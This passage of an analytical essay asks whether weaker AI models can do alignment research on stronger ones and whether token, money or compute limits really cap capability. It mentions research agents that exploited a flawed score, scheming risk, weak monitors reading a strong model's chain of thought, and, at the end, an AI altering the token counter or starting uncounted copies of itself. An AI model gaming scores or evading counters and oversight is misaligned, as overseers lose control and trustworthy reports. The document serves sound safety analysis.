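Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate and eight hours a day, the two people in the weak-to-strong study would have cost about $17,000, roughly as much as the agents, which did far better. But in METR's NanoGPT runs, people made better use of larger budgets. Both tasks have a clear score, so a clear score alone doesn't ensure that an AI will use extra time well.

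The main experiments in both studies used a single model as the researcher, so they can't show how much extra time would make up for a weaker one. A smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to testing this. In it, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, and could do so only by writing training data. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best needed only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

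This is encouraging for a plan in which weaker AIs align stronger ones, but the two models were very close in capability. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The early version had also already received some alignment training, and the researchers judged Sonnet 5's work by the same kind of audit score it had been improving.

### Research that nobody can score

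Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" research, progress means a better score on a clear measure. Ordinary empirical science needs more judgement, such as whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean, but researchers can test their interpretations with further experiments. In conceptual research, people can evaluate an idea only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include identifying threats that can't yet be tested, setting an overall strategy and making the case that a system is safe.

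The two Anthropic studies are almost entirely about raising a score. People chose the problem and built a trustworthy way to score it. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose the weak-to-strong problem because it suits automation unusually well, and suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible when there is a score to identify the successes, but a handoff also requires conceptual work, where extra attempts help much less.

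Suppose that a fraction p of a model's proposals are good, and that a reviewer accepts a fraction h of the good ones and f of the bad ones. The share of accepted proposals that are good is

ph / (ph + (1 − p)f).

The number of proposals doesn't appear in this formula. More time produces more good proposals, but it produces more convincing bad ones in the same proportion. With invented figures, and h = 0.9 throughout:

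| Researcher | Good proposals (p) | Bad proposals accepted (f) | Accepted proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, reliable score | 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Strong model, reliable score | 10% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Weak model, human judgement | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Strong model, human judgement | 10% | 20% | 33% |

The weak model with plenty of time is nearly as good a source of ideas as the strong one when there is a reliable score, but when people have to judge by argument alone, most of what they accept from the weak model is wrong. More time might also raise p, since a model can use it to check and improve an idea, but only if it can recognise its own mistakes.

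Carlsmith is fairly optimistic despite this problem. He thinks AIs could do a huge amount of empirical research on how to evaluate AIs, such as testing whether debates between models help people judge difficult claims. People could then use those methods on conceptual work. He is also cautiously optimistic that building AIs as good at alignment research as top human experts won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Anthropic has a similar hope for its weak-to-strong research, which might help train AIs to judge work that has no clear score.

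When people can't judge the research directly, Carlsmith suggests looking at how the AI produced it. They can study how the AI behaves in similar situations where they know the answer, and they can examine its internal workings. A long, readable chain of thought would be useful evidence of this kind, which favours the weaker model even on conceptual work.

### The case for the restrained strong model

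The strong model is better when good judgement is scarce. In the table's example, a reviewer has to read 100 of the weak model's proposals to find one good one, but only 10 of the strong model's. People's time is the bottleneck in Greenblatt and Stastny's plan, so saving reviewers' time could matter more than the cost of running either model. An AI that works alone for months also needs to be reliable, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models were more reliable on most benchmarks.

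More attempts also give an AI more chances to exploit a flawed score, as the weak-to-strong agents did. A stronger model that needs only a few attempts has fewer such chances, although it may be better at finding the flaws. Cheating also rises slightly with reasoning effort, which counts in favour of a small budget.

However, a small reasoning budget might remove the judgement for which the developer chose the strong model. If good judgement comes mostly from what a model learned in training, it should remain when the budget is reduced. If it comes from considering objections at length, a restrained strong model could give wrong answers quickly and confidently. Experiments so far have mostly used tasks with known answers, so they can't show which is closer to the truth.

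Greenblatt and Stastny prefer weaker AIs, but they guess that, with a typical developer, slightly more of the risk comes from AIs that aren't aligned, wise or competent enough than from scheming. They think scheming accounts for most of the remaining risk when a developer is careful and has months to spend. If so, the careful developer has more to gain from a weaker model that people can monitor. A developer in a hurry might need the stronger model's judgement more, but would have less time to check whether it is scheming.

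A developer could also give the extra time to a weak model that monitors the strong one. Guan and colleagues found that weak monitors caught more when they had more inference compute, and that the extra compute helped more when the monitors could read the strong model's chain of thought. The strong model needs a budget large enough to write out its reasoning for this to work well, so the developer would have to restrain it less.

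## Whether a compute limit is an upper limit on capability

A developer who gives a strong model a small token budget needs that budget to limit the model's capability for as long as people use it. But the budget restricts only the number of tokens. Users can run the model again, and future tools might get more out of each token. A compute limit is an upper limit on capability only if other factors stay fixed, and which factors must stay fixed depends on what the limit counts.

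### Four limits

A developer can limit the tokens in each call to the model, the tokens used on each task, the money spent, or the total computation across all running copies.

| Limit | What would have to stay fixed for it to bound capability |
|---|---|
| Tokens per call | the number of calls, and how much the model can carry over from one call to the next |
| Tokens per task | the number of attempts, what counts as one task, and the help available from other models and people |
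| Money | prices, and the choice of models the money can buy |
| Total computation across all copies | how much useful work each operation does, what the model is able to do at all, and the absence of copies running elsewhere |

None of the four restricts the opaque reasoning a model does inside its network for each token. They all assume that nobody retrains the model or gives it better tools.

A limit per call is the easiest to get around. AISI's 16,000-token limit on the reasoning in each call still let a model use up to 30 million tokens on a software task. Such a limit does restrict how long a model can think before it has to act or answer. That might matter for a problem that can't be split into steps, but most long projects consist of many short steps.

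A limit per task covers all of those calls, but someone has to define a task. A user could send the same problem from 300 accounts, or split a forbidden project into pieces that look unrelated. Limiting the average per task isn't enough either, because a model with an average budget of 1 million tokens over 100 tasks could spend nearly 100 million on one of them. METR notes that giving every task the same budget is different from dividing an average budget according to difficulty.

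### Repeated attempts

If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 63% after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300. In general, it takes about 3/p attempts to reach 95%, where p is the chance of success per attempt. So a model that nearly always fails within its budget can still succeed for someone who runs it 300 times and can recognise a correct answer.

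When the same model starts afresh each time, its attempts at a single problem are approximately independent. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed a small Llama model's attempts at 500 mathematics problems, with 256 attempts per problem in each of five sessions. The model's chance of solving a given problem hardly changed from one session to the next.

The formula overestimates how many problems get solved when p is an average over different problems. About 27% of the Llama model's single attempts were right. If every problem had a 27% chance of being solved on each attempt, 256 attempts would solve practically all of them, but the model solved only 88% at least once. In an extreme case, where half the problems have a 54% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 27%, but no number of attempts will solve more than half.

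Real benchmarks usually contain many problems with small but nonzero chances. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if their distribution follows a power law near zero, the share still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as

C/k^α,

where C is a constant and α is smaller when more of the problems are very hard. If α is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. Gains keep coming, but each costs far more than the one before.

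*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured these gains at scale before reasoning models existed. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the software issues in a benchmark when given one attempt at each and 56% when given 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. On the MATH benchmark, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters left 17.1% of problems unsolved after 100 attempts and 1.6% after 10,000, which is close to what an α of 0.5 would give.

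Very weak models sometimes gained the most. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% on MATH to 57% when given 10,000 attempts. Some of those successes were probably lucky guesses, since many answers in school mathematics are small whole numbers. But on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, every Pythia model scored zero even after 10,000 attempts, so repetition didn't help where the models lacked the skill entirely.

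Newer models also solve more problems when run repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the benchmark's problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the hardest tier at least once in ten extra runs, which equals the score of GPT-5.4 Pro, the more expensive version. If a developer had withheld the Pro version for safety, a user who could run the ordinary version ten times and check the answers would have lost little capability.

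### Recognising a correct answer

So far, a problem has counted as solved if any attempt was right. A user who can't tell which attempt was right needs another way to choose, such as taking the most common answer. The Llama model in Bay and Yearick's analysis gave a correct answer at least once on 88% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct on only 45%. The 45% figure barely changed after about 64 attempts. More attempts can even reduce the chance of choosing correctly, because if the model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong, more attempts make that answer more likely to be the most common one.

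Brown and colleagues had found the same gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it. When the number of attempts at each MATH problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share solved when the best automatic method chose the answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Repeated attempts could make a token limit less effective against attacks than against useful work, because a hacker knows immediately whether an attempt has worked, while conceptual research gives no such signal. This is a problem for a developer who wants a model that can do safety research but can't do much harm.

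In practice, though, hacking attempts aren't fully independent. A failed attack may alert the network's defenders, who then fix the weakness or block the attacker. A developer can also suspend accounts that repeatedly attempt the same forbidden task. The formula describes an attacker who can fail hundreds of times without consequences, such as by practising on a private copy of the target's software.

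Using several different models doesn't necessarily make attempts more independent either. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine AI judges whose errors were so similar that their nine votes were worth only about two independent ones. In Epoch AI's data, of the 165 FrontierMath problems that some model had solved, 140 were solved in at least two of the six groups of runs.

### One long run or several short ones

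A user with a limited number of tokens per task can still choose how to use them. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. The table gives percentages averaged over their six models. A task counts as solved by the ten runs if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Any of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 |
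| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| HLE | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 |

Testing only single long runs would have underestimated performance on HLE with the same number of tokens by 19 points. On HealthBench the gap is 28 points, although "solved" there means only scoring above the median. Splitting the budget into shorter runs helped least on tasks that require a lot of work in one environment. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs outperformed one long run only once the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens.

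Newer models generally gained less from the split. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. If this continues, the total number of tokens will become a slightly better measure of what a model can do. But a developer still has to test both arrangements, because users will choose whichever works.

### What failed attempts rule out

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proved that the results of n attempts per problem generally don't determine the results of more than n. If a share f of problems is unsolved after n attempts, that share alone shows only that between f^(k/n) and f would remain unsolved after a larger number k. For example, if a developer runs every dangerous task 16 times and half remain unsolved, anything from almost none to half could remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

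Counting how often each problem was solved narrows the range. Singh and Singh tried this on four sets of results published by Brown and colleagues, for which the failure rate after many more attempts was known. With 16 attempts per problem, the predicted failure rate at 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and over 2,600 in the worst. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty on the MATH problems fell to about 3%. Testing more problems 16 times each doesn't help in the same way, because the missing information is about rare successes on each problem.

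The failure rate is somewhere between 0.001% and 2.6%, a 2,600-fold range, so the score is between 97.4% and 99.999%. That uncertainty hardly matters for a school mathematics test, but it matters a great deal to a developer who worries about the one hardest task in the set.

Epoch AI's experiment on FrontierMath shows how much effort it takes to establish a ceiling. After the 32 runs, Epoch gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten problems the model had never solved, and it solved none of them. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a thousand straight failures would be almost impossible. But if the chance were 0.1%, there would be a 37% probability of a thousand straight failures, and 3,000 attempts at any one of these problems would probably solve it.

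Epoch AI extrapolated from the shrinking gains that GPT-5 would never solve more than about half the problems, however often it ran, and that all the models of October 2025 together would solve less than 70%. Both figures were rough guesses. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), of the 290 problems in these tiers, a new version in June 2026 corrected 123 and removed 5. Some problems that had looked out of reach may have had wrong answer keys.

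The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version. This shows how soon one model's ceiling stops being the limit for a user who can switch to another. It doesn't refute the estimate for GPT-5, which nobody meant to apply to later models.

### What the same money buys

For a user who pays for each attempt, the useful figure is the expected cost of a success, which METR calculates as the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. At $1 an attempt and a 1% chance, a success costs about $100. A spending limit therefore accounts for repeated attempts, and it also reflects differences in price between models. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts with the DeepSeek model fixed more software issues than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost $10.80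 in total instead of $51.

However, prices fall. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of reaching a series of fixed scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with the cheapest model available at each date. The median fall was about 73-fold a year. Estimates of this kind vary enormously. A weighted average was 32,000-fold, mostly because OpenAI's o1 was so expensive when it first reached one of the scores. Excluding that score reduced the average to 27-fold.

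*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall in prices, of 5 to 10 times a year, on tests of science, mathematics and software. It used prices from April 2024 to November 2025, which leaves out the first rapid price cuts. The rate depended strongly on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, and the cost of the lowest range only 1.7-fold. Costs therefore fall fastest for newly reached capabilities, which are the ones a developer is most likely to be restricting.

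Most of the fall comes from new models that do the same work with less computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms, broadly defined to include training data and distillation, contribute about a 3-fold fall each year. Hardware and competition account for the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys rises only about 1.3-fold a year.

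| Yearly fall in cost | Work the same money buys after two years | Time until it buys ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (hardware only) | 1.7 times | almost 9 years |
| 3-fold (algorithms only) | 9 times | about 2 years |
| 5-fold | 25 times | 17 months |
| 10-fold | 100 times | 1 year |
| 73-fold | about 5,300 times | 6 months |

A spending limit on one unchanged model should loosen at a rate closer to the top row. Better software for running the model would loosen it somewhat faster. In speculative sampling, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. The company could also suddenly cut its prices, so a developer who wants the limit to last should measure it in operations or tokens instead of dollars.

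If users can choose any model, the limit loosens much faster. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) assumes that the cost of inference falls 9-fold each year and calculates that a fixed budget would then run a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. The same money also pays for some new tasks, because newer models can do some that older ones couldn't do at any budget AISI tried.

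Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the leading models on these tests costs 3 to 18 times more each year. A user with a fixed spending limit therefore falls further behind the frontier, even as their own capability grows. That could be reassuring if the danger depends on being ahead of everyone else's defences, but not if it depends on reaching a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to design a weapon.

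### Counting every copy

A limit on total computation closes most of the gaps that the other limits leave. Spreading work across 300 accounts or dividing it up differently doesn't avoid the limit, because every operation counts toward it. A company that owns its chips can measure this total fairly well, but the total leaves out work done on customers' own machines or with stolen copies of the weights.

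Even a limit that counts all computation restricts the amount of thinking but not its quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the two in a model of AI research. Capability is the share α of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computation produces on those tasks. The tasks complement each other, so too little work on one holds back the research as a whole. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, compares this with the older assumption that enough first-year students could match a great researcher.

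With a fixed number of human researchers and unlimited computation, research in this model can be at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the humans would produce alone. Here σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, the ceiling is about 6 times the human rate. At 80% it is about 60 times and at 90% over 350. Below full automation, then, there is a ceiling that more copies can't break through, though it rises quickly with each new skill and soon becomes too high to offer much safety.

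The number of chips is also a poor guide to how much research AIs will produce if they can improve their own software. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, progress kept accelerating with no new chips or researchers, and efficiency was the more likely bottleneck. The model leaves out the computation needed for training and experiments, which could slow progress, and estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Even so, a developer who limits total computation but lets the AIs keep improving their algorithms hasn't set a fixed upper limit on capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reaches a similar conclusion about training. As hardware and algorithms improve, inspectors have to monitor a growing share of the world's computing power to catch a model of the same capability.

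### Improvements after training

A finished model can gain capability without using more tokens, for example if it is given better tools. In Epoch AI's collection of FrontierMath results, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system had, and it was the only one with web search. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the hardest problems apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. If a developer tests a model offline and then connects it to the internet, the test may therefore understate what the model can do.

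Prompts and steering can matter just as much. With the same weights and about 2,000 thinking tokens, R1-7B solved twice as many AIME problems under budget guidance as under budget forcing. This kind of gain requires no training, and other people may discover it after the developer has finished testing.

Further training can do more. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that training models to reason gave the same improvement on some mathematics and science tests as using ten times the training compute. At exchange rates between 1.16 and 1.4, that matches the gain from 14 to 25 times as many tokens, so one such improvement could roughly offset a twentyfold cut in a token budget. This is probably an overestimate for a model under a strict limit, since part of the gain came from longer chains of thought. A model that already reasons also can't make the same gain again. Still, the gain from reasoning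 training was unexpected, and nobody can rule out another of similar size.

Combining several improvements gives less than the sum of their effects. Villalobos and Atkinson guessed in 2023 that all the techniques they studied could together replace only two or three orders of magnitude of training compute, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. Their guess predates reasoning models, but it at least suggests that the gains from combining techniques are limited.

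Rules could slow some of these improvements. According to Ruiloba Portilla, a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban further training of finished models if it used more than 10²³ operations. That would stop the largest efforts but wouldn't restrict prompts, tools or a small amount of fine-tuning.

### The case for relying on a limit

Defenders of compute limits can point out that an attacker's costs rise quickly as the chance of success per attempt falls. AISI's hacking runs, each capped at 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts make a success likely and cost $3,000, which is no obstacle. If the chance is one in a million, a likely success takes 3 million attempts, about $30 million and up to 150 trillion tokens, which a company would notice unless it was very careless.

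Longer runs also bring diminishing returns. Each doubling of GPT-5's attempts at FrontierMath added less than the last: the second run added 5.4 points, while going from 16 runs to 32 added 1.5. Ruiloba Portilla concluded from the plateaus in public test results that a given amount of training compute sets an upper limit on what inference can add. AISI's flat curves support this for some tasks, but on the capture-the-flag tasks every model was still improving at the largest budget.

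The defence is strongest when one developer runs one fixed model on its own hardware. The developer can count every token and refuse to raise the limit, and prices don't matter. Most of the dramatic figures above describe users who are free to change models, or an industry that keeps producing new ones. For an AI working on alignment inside a single company, they are mainly a reason to retest the model after any update.

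But a company can remove its own limit. A limit in the sales terms does not restrict what the company's own researchers, or AIs working for them, may use.

### What a developer would need to show

Before relying on a limit, a developer should test the model with a budget well above what it will have in use. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability over a range of budgets, along with the number of attempts and the feedback, because one score at one budget can mislead. For example, suppose a safety policy treats 40% on FrontierMath as a warning sign. GPT-5 scores below 40% with one attempt per problem and above it with eight, so the policy is ambiguous unless it also specifies the budget.

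The number of test attempts needed depends on how many attempts users could make. If a model fails at a task n times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Suppose users could make 300 attempts and the developer wants their total chance of success to be under 5%. The chance per attempt must then be below about 1 in 6,000, and showing this directly takes about 18,000 failed attempts. At $10 per attempt, the test costs $180,000 for one task, 60 times what the users would spend.

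A developer can test a task with fewer runs if it has separate steps. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Only about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and it takes 709 attempts to get even odds of a success. Someone who tested each step separately could estimate the 50% success rates from a few dozen runs and multiply them to get the rate for the whole problem. This works only if the testers know the steps and the model can't find a way around them, but it would reveal some dangers that testers would miss after hundreds of failed attempts at the whole task.

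The developer also needs a margin for improvements it hasn't thought of. A result that holds at ten times the permitted budget leaves little margin, because reasoning training alone helped as much as a more than tenfold increase in tokens. A hundredfold margin would cover one improvement of this size and several extra attempts. But the developer can't show that this margin exists if testing at a hundred times the permitted budget is too expensive, as it often will be for long tasks, where even the permitted budget may be tens of millions of tokens. The evidence also no longer applies once anyone changes the model's tools or instructions, or trains it further.

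Finally, the limit holds only if the model's weights and the software that counts tokens are secure. Someone who steals the weights can run the model for as long as they like, and can retrain it if the limit comes from capped training or distillation. An AI that writes much of a company's code might be able to change the counter or start copies of itself that aren't counted, so the developer would have to deny the AI access to that software and the power to raise the limit.
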